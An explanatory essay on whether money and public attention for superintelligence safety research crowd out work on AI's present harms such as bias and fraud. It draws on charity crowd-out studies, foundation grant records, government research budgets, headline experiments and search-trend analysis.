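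In *Lift and Shift*, Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017) tracked 4.5 million donations day by day. The donors were 107,559 people in Britain who used special accounts for charitable giving, and they gave to more than 80,000 charities between 2009 and 2014. In that period the Disasters Emergency Committee, an alliance of thirteen aid charities, launched six national appeals. Scharf and colleagues compared donations in the twenty weeks after each appeal with donations at other times, adjusting for season and day of the week.

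Over the twenty weeks, donations to the aid charities were about 70 per cent above usual, and total donations were almost 7 per cent above usual. Donations to other charities were 10 per cent higher than usual in the first five weeks, then fell below their usual level by enough to roughly cancel out the gain. Donors had apparently brought forward gifts they would have made anyway, so a researcher who looked only at the first five weeks would have wrongly concluded that disaster appeals benefit other charities too.

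If the aid charities' gain had come entirely from other charities, those charities would have lost 4.5 per cent of their donations, a loss that Scharf and colleagues could confidently reject. Their best estimate is a loss of 0.8 per cent, which implies a crowd-out rate of just under 0.2, but that rate is very uncertain. A rate of 0.5 would mean a loss of only about 2.3 per cent, which is well within the margin of error they report in their appendix, so the study does not rule out substantial crowding out.

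The average also hides differences between causes. Health charities lost about 5 per cent over the twenty weeks. But after the annual telethons for BBC Children in Need and Comic Relief, both the telethon charities and the others gained, and the others did not lose the money later. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022), Sarah Smith suggested that an appeal reminds people to give to other charities too. The 2017 paper had argued against this explanation, because only people who gave to the disaster appeals increased their other donations. Perhaps the reminder works only on people the appeal has already persuaded to give. The donor in the example who becomes interested in AI through superintelligence and then pays for bias audits would be similar.

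### Why a cause can survive competition

Scharf and colleagues explain these results with a model in which people give partly for the "warm glow", the satisfaction of having given. In the model, a disaster appeal increases the satisfaction donors get from each pound they give to disaster relief. Donors then give more in total, but they also switch towards disaster relief if it can replace the satisfaction of giving to other charities. Other charities lose money only if this switching outweighs the increase in total giving.

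In the simplest version of the model, other charities lose exactly when σ is greater than the absolute value of γ. Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily the donor exchanges one kind of warm glow for the other, and γ is the price elasticity of warm glow as a whole, which measures how strongly the donor responds when its price falls. For example, if |γ| is 2, other charities lose when σ is 3, but both causes gain when σ is 1.5. As |γ| approaches 1, total giving stops responding to appeals, and other charities lose whenever σ is greater than 1, which is the definition of substitutes.

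Scharf and colleagues infer from the pattern of gifts over time that donors treated disaster relief and other charities as substitutes, although the other charities as a group lost almost nothing. Similarly, a foundation's staff may well say that they weigh superintelligence research against work on bias, even if neither cause has lost money. A cause would lose money only if the foundation's total giving also failed to grow enough to make up for the switch.

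Money for a cause can also come from outside charity, which a study of charities alone would miss. Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues, in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, found that donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9 per cent in the six weeks after foreign disasters, while political donations fell by 18.8 per cent. These percentages do not give a crowd-out rate, because the two totals differ in size, but they suggest that some of the apparently new money for charity may have come from political giving.

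### From ordinary donors to large foundations

Donors who respond to tornadoes and televised appeals are very different from the few large foundations that matter most in the dispute about AI. The British records include some large gifts, up to £1.5 million in a month, but very few donors on that scale. Scharf and colleagues set million-pound donors aside because their gifts, worth nearly £2 billion in 2016, went to only about 300 charities and were irrelevant to most others. Those gifts matter most to a small research field that depends on a few rich funders. The American tax data don't show how rich donors respond either. Deryugina told the University of Illinois News Bureau that she and Marx had no data to break the results down by income.

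A household that sees a disaster on television can skip a restaurant meal and give the money to the victims, but a programme officer at a foundation usually works within a budget that the board approved months earlier. Another grant for superintelligence research may well mean one fewer for something else. This makes crowding out more likely within a single budget year, though over several years the board can enlarge the programme and a living founder can add money.

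The British study suggests that restricted money does not always lead to crowding out. Account holders cannot withdraw their deposits or spend more than their balance, which should encourage them to give to one charity at the expense of another. Total donations rose anyway, and other charities as a group lost very little. But account holders could add money at any time, whereas a programme officer has to persuade the board to increase the budget.

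The average crowd-out rate describes a group of 100,000 donors reasonably well because unusual decisions largely cancel out. When the donors are a handful of foundations, the largest can determine the result almost alone. If the fixed-budget donor in the earlier example gave $100 million instead of $10 million, all of it diverted from work on other AI threats, the combined rate would rise from 0.27 to 0.82, even though the other two donors behaved as before.

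The charity studies therefore give good reason not to assume that every dollar for superintelligence research is taken from work on bias or fraud. They cannot supply a crowd-out rate for AI, because that rate depends on how particular foundations organise their giving. The rate could be close to 1 at a foundation that makes research on control compete with bias audits for a single annual AI budget. It would be close to 0 at a foundation with separate programmes for the two, at least until the board next sets their budgets.

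## Money: who pays for which research, and whether it has moved

Coefficient Giving pays for more superintelligence research than all other known private donors together. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

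Other figures for 2025 differ because they count different things. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports $157 million for technical safety research alone, up from $46 million in 2024. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide for people seeking grants or jobs in the field, gets $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's published grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general.

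Some of this money helps with other AI threats too. Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress and is adding work on the economics of AI. The economics work should help people who study job loss. The money for Redwood Research, more than $70 million over two years, belongs much more clearly to superintelligence research, because Redwood works on keeping control of models that misbehave.

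Manifund lists twelve other funders. The table combines the seven smallest.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What makes the figure uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1,000M | Partly covers other catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | An estimate; includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | The 2026 target no longer appears on its website |
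| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | The 2026 figure is a maximum for all its causes, including animal welfare |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | A target from a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Mostly, but not only, existential risk from AI |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M | Includes money that larger funders passed on |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both totals count some money twice, for example when Coefficient funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that makes small grants of its own. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture. A bigger problem is that many of the 2026 figures are targets, maximums or estimates, and donors do not always give what they promise. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money apparently never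 arrived.

### Donors to work on other AI threats

Spending on other AI threats is harder to add up, because foundations pay for it through programmes on civil rights, labour, journalism and education. The largest pledge comes from Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations that includes Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar. According to the MacArthur Foundation's announcement, in 2025 they promised $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. Not all of this will go to threats, since work on education can include helping schools use AI well.

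Most of the pledge is also hard to trace, because each foundation can meet its share through its existing programmes. The coalition's common fund is easier to trace. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for ten organisations, including Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) and the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. Another $3 million pays for public discussions about AI in libraries, and $10 million is for an open call. MacArthur separately announced $10 million in grants to support the coalition.

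The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gives a similar amount each year. Its total grew from $66.4 million (Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, *Foundation awards $66.4 million to advance AI and data solutions*, 2023) to $73.5 million in 2024 and $75.8 million in 2025. These totals should not count in full, because much of the money pays for useful applications of AI, such as tools for modelling carbon in the ocean, rather than for protection against AI.

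The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, funds both causes. In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion, which Beaty (2026) reported under a headline about jobs that AI may destroy, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs*. The foundation plans to divide the money among medical research, jobs and the economy, "AI resilience" and community programmes. The resilience programme includes research on the safety of AI models, biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. By late September the foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures that Manifund quotes. By 1 November it had not published a list of its resilience grants.

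Such totals mislead because they can include grants that hardly count as research on AI threats. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $50 million for community organisations and another $50 million to come in 2026. The first $40.5 million went to 208 groups as unrestricted grants, which they could spend on ordinary running costs.

In 2025 foundations probably gave several times as much to superintelligence research as to research on present harms, and the gap grew in 2026. But much of the money spent against other AI threats doesn't come from foundations. Banks pay for fraud detection and companies pay for cybersecurity because they lose money when criminals succeed. Hardly anyone except the companies trying to build a superintelligence has a comparable commercial reason to study one.

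Coefficient's biosecurity grants also narrow the gap. They rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026. Some of this work would protect people against a virus that terrorists had designed with AI, one of the other AI threats. Work on that threat gained money from the same donor in the same years as superintelligence research did.

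### Governments and companies

The British government's AI Security Institute is one of the largest public funders. DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, planned £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. This is a cut even before inflation, at a time when private donors multiplied their spending. The institute studies both criminal misuse and loss of control, so its budget can't be assigned entirely to either cause.

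The UK AI Security Institute's grant programmes are easier to classify. The Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems act as their operators intend, which is mostly superintelligence research. The UK government put the fund at £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute says the first round supported more than 60 projects, with up to £1 million each. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a separate £5 million fund, which offers up to £200,000 per project for work on misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure. That work is mostly about other AI threats.

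Companies contribute to several of these funds and have started a few of their own. Manifund lists a commitment from October 2026 by the chip maker Nvidia to provide computing time "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with human experts, promised $5 million for safety research. An industry fund of just over $10 million, which the Frontier Model Forum set up in 2023, seems to be winding down. The companies probably spend far more on their own safety staff, but their accounts do not show how much. A published figure would be hard to interpret anyway, because the same engineer may work on preventing a model from insulting customers and on preventing it from deceiving its operators.

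### Would these donors have paid for work on present harms?

When these budgets were much smaller, Viktoriya Krakovna argued that superintelligence research was not taking money from anyone. Krakovna is a safety researcher at Google DeepMind who helped found the Future of Life Institute, which published her post *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018) on its website. She noted that much of the money for long-term safety came from donors with a particular interest in it, such as Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), who would probably not have funded safety work that was useful only for existing systems. She described funding for the two causes as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much".

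On the crowd-out rate, she claimed that the money was not fungible. She was right that what a donor would otherwise have done with the money matters more than the size of the grant. But she offered no evidence about what Musk or Open Philanthropy would have done instead, so her conclusion needs checking for each large donor.

Coefficient Giving fits her argument well. Its chief executive says it tries to arrange its spending so that an extra dollar does about as much good in one fund as in another, and he admits to "some zero-sum budget decisions" between funds. AI safety therefore competes with Coefficient's other causes, but the other large ones are global health, farm animals, economic growth and biosecurity. Coefficient also made the pledge described in GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026); GiveWell recommends charities that prevent deaths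 from diseases such as malaria. If Coefficient stopped funding superintelligence research, the money would more likely buy mosquito nets than pay for work on other AI threats, such as audits of credit algorithms.

A critic could reply that donors' interests can change. Coefficient's chief executive writes that he used to doubt whether AI risk was as important as his colleagues thought, and that years of rapid progress changed his mind. Someone who could persuade a billionaire to care about superintelligence might have persuaded the same billionaire to care about surveillance. This is a good objection when applied to donors who have just become rich from AI and have not yet chosen a cause. Coefficient expects many such donors, and both it and Longview advise wealthy people on where to give. If superintelligence research takes future money from work on present harms, that may well happen through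 this advice, and a list of grants would not show it.

Musk, the other donor Krakovna named, founded the AI company xAI in 2023 and now spends far more on AI development than he ever gave to either kind of research.

Several funders do pay for both causes, which her argument did not fully allow for:

- Krakovna mentioned that the Future of Life Institute's first grants included some for the economic and legal effects of AI. Its eight grants for 2025 came to $7.08 million, of which $1.95 million went to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose name covers both camps.
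- The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the programmer Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, from Moskovitz, recommended $8.02 million under a "Fairness" heading in its main round of 2026, out of $63.13 million. The heading alone does not show how much of this concerns biased algorithms.
- The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, also supports meetings at which scientists from different countries discuss AI safety. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for them in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.
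- Ford gave $200,000 in November 2023 to a working group on AI policy that was to deal with "near- and long-term harms".

Packard's 2026 grant comes closest to a transfer of money from other AI threats. Packard paid its 2025 grant from a budget for special initiatives, but the 2026 grant came from its programme on democracy, rights and governance, which might otherwise have funded a proposal about surveillance. If the grant did displace such a proposal, the loss was at most $150,000. No large foundation is known to have closed a programme on present harms to pay for superintelligence research.

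The OpenAI Foundation could become the exception. Its planned billion for the year covers both jobs and AI resilience, so it has to divide that total. It describes economic effects as part of its resilience agenda but is developing a separate programme for them. If it fixes a budget for each, the two will compete whenever it revises those budgets. Both programmes are new, and so far neither has lost anything to the other.

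### What happened to AI ethics organisations

The fear that warnings about extinction would draw funding away from AI ethics was strongest in 2023, so comparing grants made before and after that year offers a rough test. Ford and MacArthur are natural funders to examine because they supported three organisations known for work on present harms: the Algorithmic Justice League, founded by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini; AI for the People, which campaigns on the harm that new technologies do to Black people; and DAIR.

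| Recipient | Grants before 2023 | Grants in 2023 | Grants in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford: $0.21M (2019), $0.20M (2020), $0.57M over five years (2021) | Ford: $1.33M over three years; MacArthur: $0.50M over two years | Ford: $0.71M over two years |
| AI for the People | Ford: $0.30M (2021); MacArthur: $0.20M over two years (2021) | MacArthur: $0.35M over two years | – |
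| DAIR | Ford: $1.00M over three years (2021); MacArthur: $1.00M over two years (2021) | Ford: $1.10M over two years | Ford: $1.25M over 21 months and $1.00M over three years; MacArthur: $0.80M over 22 months; Humanity AI: $0.50M |

Ford approved its large grants to the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR in August 2023, three months after the one-sentence statement on extinction. On 1 November 2023, ten American philanthropies, including Ford and MacArthur, pledged more than $200 million to work against AI's present harms. They set no deadline, so nobody can calculate how much they pledged per year.

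These grants rule out an immediate collapse in funding but are otherwise weak evidence. Foundations often take months to approve a grant, and Ford may have largely decided on the August grants before the warnings became famous. The MacArthur grants of 2023 may even have come before the warnings. The three organisations are also among the best known in AI ethics, and a funder with less to spend might protect them while dropping obscure ones.

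Even if the timing were perfect, a rise in funding for work on present harms would not rule out crowding out. ChatGPT had just made foundations want to understand AI, and funding might have risen more without the talk of extinction. The pledge of November 2023 raises the opposite possibility, that some foundations gave more to work on present harms because they thought the extinction warnings were drawing attention away from it. The crowd-out rate for those grants would then be negative.

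The later grants are more informative, because by 2025 funders had had two years to change their minds. Ford's October 2025 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League comes to about $355,000 a year, down from $443,000 a year in the 2023 grant, though the two probably overlap by several months. According to the Ford Foundation's *General Support* record, DAIR received $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026, or about $714,000 a year, up from $550,000 a year in the 2023 grant and about $333,000 a year in the 2021 grant. Ford added $1 million for a cooperative of African-language technology companies, which is closer to building useful AI than to studying its harms.

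MacArthur's annual funding for DAIR, by contrast, fell slightly. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists a grant of $800,000 over 22 months, or about $436,000 a year, compared with the $500,000 a year paid by the 2021 grant. Including the money from Humanity AI, DAIR still won $3.55 million in new grants in 2025 and 2026, more than in 2021 and 2023 together. AI Now also received $1.015 million from Ford in November 2025.

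AI for the People's 2021 grant from the Ford Foundation ended in March 2023, too early for the warnings about extinction to have influenced the choice of end date. The MacArthur Foundation lists three grants to the group between 2020 and 2023, totaling $570,000.

The sudden loss of a large donor is a better test, and one occurred in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and a charitable fund that had quickly become a large donor to AI safety disappeared with it. In the following year, Ford and MacArthur made several of their largest grants to AI ethics, rather than cutting that funding to make up for the loss. The boom that followed ChatGPT could have hidden a small transfer of money from AI ethics to AI safety, but probably not a large one.

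### American research grants and the cuts of 2025

Crowding out is more likely at a public research agency, because legislators fix its budget and the same officials choose among computer scientists of every kind. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded both causes. In 2019 it and Amazon began a joint programme on fairness in AI, worth about $20 million. In 2023 it opened another $20 million programme, on "safe learning-enabled systems". This one funds research on how to show that a system that learns from data will stay within safe limits in unfamiliar conditions, which matters for self-driving cars as well as for superintelligence. Open Philanthropy paid part of the cost, so some of the new safety money was never available for fairness research.

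Research on bias then lost funding. In April 2025 the NSF began terminating grants that did not match its new priorities, and it named misinformation and diversity, equity and inclusion among the affected subjects. It ended more than 1,500 grants within a few months, most of them unrelated to AI. The cuts followed President Trump's executive orders against diversity programmes and against what his administration regarded as government censorship. Senator Ted Cruz had already published a list of more than 3,400 NSF grants that he considered political. Research on algorithmic bias was easy to target because researchers describe it in terms of race, gender and equity, which the list's compilers were looking for.

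None of this required an argument about superintelligence. The administration also proposed cutting the NSF's overall budget by more than half, which suggests it was not trying to free up money for safety research.

But American agencies have since begun to fund the kind of work safety researchers want. The NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, run a programme called AI Forge for university research on interpretability, control, robustness and assurance. Manifund reports awards of about $1.5 million for one year. The fairness grants would probably have ended even without AI Forge, and this administration probably would not have spent the new money on fairness, so the change in budgets probably doesn't mean that the government moved money from fairness to control. Under a government that supported both subjects, however, AI Forge and a revived fairness programme could easily compete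 for the same appropriation.

In Britain, research on AI threats also competes with AI development for public money. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main research funder, has committed £1.6 billion over four years directly to AI, its largest single area of investment. Much of this will help people develop and apply AI. The AI Security Institute's planned budget for the same four years is £240 million, equal to 15 per cent of the £1.6 billion. A minister who wanted more money for research on bias could find it more easily in the £1.6 billion than in a £27 million fund for alignment.

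### The money for AI development

All these sums are tiny beside the cost of building AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after their first-quarter results. Some of this will pay for things like warehouses, but data centres and chips account for most of the growth. The high estimate for private funding of superintelligence research is $1.85 billion a year. At the planned rate, the four companies would spend that much in about 22 hours, and Humanity AI's yearly average in a little over an hour.

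The size of AI development spending does not show that it takes money from work on other AI threats. If Microsoft cancelled a data centre, its shareholders would not send the money to Gebru's institute. But the sum is so large that diverting even a tiny fraction of it would matter. If superintelligence research took ten cents from work on other AI threats for every dollar it received, the loss on $1.85 billion would be $185 million. AI development would cause the same loss by taking only about a fortieth of a cent per dollar. Nobody has measured either rate, but AI development does affect the cost of research in ways that superintelligence research can hardly match.

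The AI boom has made researchers and computing more expensive. Coefficient says its grantees need larger budgets for computing and for salaries that attract the best people. Its chief executive reports that some of the people it tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at an AI company. An ethics group that needs a machine-learning engineer hires in the same market with a much smaller budget, so its grant buys less work than it would have before the boom.

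AI development also creates donors, but not equally for both causes. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Coefficient expects the AI boom to bring new philanthropists, many of whom will probably know and trust safety researchers. This could widen the gap between the two causes without reducing the smaller one's funding. Funders with stakes in AI companies also have an interest in those companies' success. Coefficient, which invests in AI and biosecurity companies, has tried to avoid this by donating its shares in them to the Against Malaria Foundation.

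Ford has no such connection to the boom, but it has a $16 billion endowment. American law requires private foundations to spend roughly 5 per cent of their assets each year, which for Ford means about $800 million. The $2.25 million it awarded DAIR in 2025 was less than 0.3 per cent of that. To double its support for DAIR, Ford would have to take money from its own programmes on other subjects, and Coefficient's grants would not prevent it from doing so.

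## Public attention: whether fear of superintelligence lowers concern about present harms

Fear of superintelligence could lower public concern about bias, fraud or surveillance even if no foundation redirects its grants. Most critics who say this do not explain how it would happen. Four AI researchers, including Richards and Agüera y Arcas, offered an explanation in an essay for the magazine *Noema* in July 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction. They argued that people and institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so public discussion tends to gather around a few subjects.

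Copying matters as much as the limit on attention. If journalists chose their subjects independently, one more article about extinction would replace one other article. But a journalist who sees rivals covering extinction may feel obliged to cover it too, and readers then talk about what they have read, so a single dramatic statement could occupy the news for weeks. People may well forget other AI threats, such as bias and fraud, if they learn from one another to think about extinction, but those threats could get more attention than before if people learn to think about AI in general.

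Richards and colleagues feared that superintelligence could take attention from work on privacy, cybersecurity and biased decisions, but also from action on climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises. Because some of the loss could fall outside AI, their argument is less useful to someone who cares mainly about present harms from AI. If stories about extinction mostly replace stories about the climate, coverage of AI bias need not fall, even though attention is limited. Richards and colleagues also conceded that talk of a rogue superintelligence could draw the public and policymakers to AI safety, though they worried that such an emotive subject might backfire.

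They objected to making extinction risk a global priority but wanted some research on it to continue. Their objection rests largely on their view that a rogue superintelligence is extremely unlikely to kill everyone. They compared this risk to that of an asteroid strike, on which societies spend little because other problems are more pressing. Russell had used an asteroid to argue for starting early, so the example can support either position, depending on how probable one thinks the disaster is.

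Some senior people at AI companies have tried to turn attention away from the risk of extinction, contrary to what the companies' critics suspect. Blaise Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google when he co-wrote the *Noema* essay, and Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems with AI deserved full attention, as Swoboda and colleagues note. Executives may also have a commercial reason to play down the risk, since people who fear extinction tend to ask for strict limits on AI development.

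### How one worry can lead to another

In July 2021 Daron Acemoğlu ended an article in the *Washington Post* by asking readers to recognise the costs AI was already imposing and "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence". Four years later he signed the appeal to prohibit its development. Scott Alexander attacked the article in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, and some of his readers defended Acemoğlu on the ground that public interest in AI is limited. Alexander answered them the next day in *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*

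He wrote that nobody argues people should worry about police officers faking evidence instead of police brutality. Concern about one adds to concern about the other, because someone who hears about either is likely to trust the police less. Nor does anyone ask people to worry about Covid in poor countries instead of obstruction in Congress. Those subjects do compete for newspaper columns, but only in the way that vineyards and space programmes compete for workers.

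Alexander suggested that worries, like charitable causes, can be complements or substitutes. He thought closely related subjects were likely to be one or the other, but that it was hard to tell which. He found it suspicious that commentators seemed to treat near-term and long-term AI risk as the only pair of worries that are substitutes.

People do argue about other subjects that attention should go to one problem rather than another. Early in 2020, many commentators told the public to worry about ordinary flu rather than the new coronavirus, and critics of space travel have long said that humanity should solve its problems on Earth before going to Mars. Topics can also compete for attention without anyone complaining. A newspaper that fills its front page with nuclear war has less room for a civil war in Ethiopia. Alexander is probably right that this competition is too small to notice across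 a whole newspaper, but it could be much more noticeable for the paper's only technology correspondent, who may not have time to write about both extinction and fraud in the same week.

Reading that experts fear losing control of AI could raise or lower people's concern about its present harms. A reader might conclude that AI companies are reckless, and then trust their products less with loans or job applications. The same reader might instead feel that an unfair credit limit is trivial next to the end of humanity, or the warning might sound like science fiction and make other warnings about AI less believable. Researchers can measure whether people rate present harms differently after reading about extinction.

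### Three experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is based on three online experiments with 10,800 people. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans on 1 February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons on 21 May, and 4,800 Americans on 13 June. Nobody took part twice. The participants came from Prolific, a website where people sign up for research studies, and the samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

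Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions: one group read about existential risk from AI, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote all the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ in topic but not in style.

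Participants then rated statements about what AI might do. In February they rated AI's capability by answering how likely it was to cause "or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that the answers mixed up how probable people thought a harm was with how serious they thought it would be. In May they therefore asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. In June they asked all three questions.

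The table gives the average effect of reading about existential risk. A dagger marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

| What people rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale 1–5) | +0.28† | – | +0.25† |
| The same (scale 1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (scale 1–5) | +0.18† | – | +0.12 |
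| The same (scale 1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms (scale 1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms (scale 1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

People who read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but they did not rate it as less capable of causing present harms. In February they rated it as more capable of causing present harms too, as one would expect if worrying about one makes people worry more about the other. The increase in June was too small to distinguish from chance.

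The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four would look significant even if the headlines had no effect. They registered the hypotheses before collecting their data, which prevents researchers from choosing a convenient hypothesis afterwards but does not prevent these chance results.

One result suggests that reading about existential risk can distract people from present harms. In May, people who had done so rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale. The corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05 but not very different from 0.049. The same people also rated present harms as slightly more likely. Perhaps, after reading about the end of humanity, they saw harms such as biased loan decisions as more probable but less important.

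The drop did not recur in June, when the estimate was +0.11. The P value that Hoes and Gilardi report implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so the June study is good evidence against an effect as large as the one in May. Half of the May participants were British, and all the May participants rated one randomly chosen statement for each kind of outcome, whereas the June participants rated every statement. Either difference might explain the discrepancy, or the May result may have been due to chance. A simple average of the two estimates is a drop of about 0.15 points, which is small and may not be real.

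The article's title is therefore somewhat too confident. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically make people less alert to present problems. This fits the results well, since reading a few headlines about extinction has at most a small effect on how seriously people take bias or job loss.

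In the same release, Gilardi said that people were much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. In the June study, participants did rate existential harm as less likely than present harms, and AI as less capable of causing it. But they rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising if existential harm means human extinction. A ten-point scale may leave too little room to express the difference. The three questions also did not measure how worried people were, and someone can fear a plane crash more than a cold while knowing that the cold is more likely.

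Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument himself, said when the article appeared that he had been wrong, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier for other reasons. He thought distraction had occurred neither in individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, nor among the campaigners who influence policy. His change of mind is weaker evidence than a measurement, but it deserves some weight because he had no obvious reason to want this conclusion.

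### Worry and attention

Hoes and Gilardi tested worry more directly than attention. Everyone in their studies had to rate present harms, including people who might not have thought about them for months. Outside a survey, someone who spends an evening reading about extinction may never think about bias, even if he would rate it a serious concern when asked. Participants also answered alone, so they could not copy one another's interests in the way Richards and colleagues describe.

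Another limitation is that the control group read nothing, so the experiment compared a story about extinction with no story. In a newspaper, the story about extinction would replace another one, possibly about fraud. To test for that loss, researchers would need to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present harms, and ask both groups some weeks later what they remembered and cared about. Hoes and Gilardi did not follow up with their participants, so the effects they found may have faded within days. They also did not study the officials and foundation staff who decide on laws and budgets.

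Psychologists suggest that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new threat lowers their concern about old ones. The Covid-19 pandemic was a natural test of this idea, since it was new, frightening and unrelated to most earlier worries. Surveys generally found that people remained about as worried about climate change as before, even though the pandemic had pushed it out of the news. Worry can therefore hold steady while attention moves elsewhere. The same may be true of AI, but its dangers are much more closely related to each other than a virus is to the climate, so fear of one could either raise concern about the others or displace it more easily.

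Environmental campaigning offers only limited evidence on whether fear of a future danger lowers concern about present harms. Air pollution contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, yet climate change, largely a future danger, gets far more publicity. Exposure to outdoor air pollution has still fallen in richer countries over the past decade, though it has hardly changed in poorer ones. Concern about the climate evidently did not prevent progress in richer countries. It may have helped, since burning the same fuels causes much of both the pollution and the warming, or it may have slowed progress.

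Hoes and Gilardi cite research on British headlines to support their remark that alarmist coverage of AI often takes up existential themes. That alone does not show that stories about present harms have become rarer. Suppose a newspaper prints 40 stories about AI in one month, with 20 about present harms and 2 about extinction. In the same month a year later, it prints 120, with 36 about present harms and 30 about extinction. The share of stories about present harms has fallen from 50 to 30 per cent, but their number has nearly doubled.

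Critics who complain that extinction dominates the conversation about AI may be right about its share of coverage, even when present harms are getting more coverage than ever. Share matters more on a front page or an evening news bulletin, where space is fixed, but the number of stories matters more to someone who wants the public to know that voice-cloning fraud exists.

### What people searched for in 2023

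Google searches reflect attention more directly than survey ratings do, because they record what people choose to look up. Swoboda and colleagues rely on a late-2023 analysis of search data from January 2022 onwards for their claim that interest in present harms held steady or grew. The analysis's author worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety camp. Interest in existential risk from AI jumped in the spring of 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI.

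ChatGPT had made people curious about everything to do with AI, so simply comparing searches before and after that spring would be misleading. The analysis instead used a causal model in which interest in a topic, such as algorithmic bias, depends on interest in existential risk, interest in AI generally, and other unobserved causes. General interest in AI also affects interest in existential risk, so the model holds general interest constant to estimate how much interest in a topic rises or falls when more people search for existential risk.

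The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic normally vary. An increase of 0.3 standard deviations would raise searches from their average level to one higher than in about 62 per cent of weeks. The last column compares the period after interest in existential risk surged with the months between ChatGPT's launch and the surge.

| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk (95% interval) | Change after the surge |
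|---|---|---|
| Copyright | −0.3 (−0.44 to −0.10) | +1.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 (−0.24 to −0.02) | +1.0 |
| Algorithmic bias | +0.2 (−0.03 to +0.39) | +0.5 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | +0.1 (−0.16 to +0.30) | −0.5 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 (+0.06 to +0.49) | +0.3 |
| Emily Bender | +0.4 (+0.20 to +0.59) | −0.1 |

The full analysis covers fourteen topics, including other AI ethics researchers and organisations. Searches for eleven of them rose after the surge. The estimated effect of interest in existential risk on searches is indistinguishable from zero for ten topics, positive for two (the Algorithmic Justice League and Bender), and negative for two (copyright and AI ethics).

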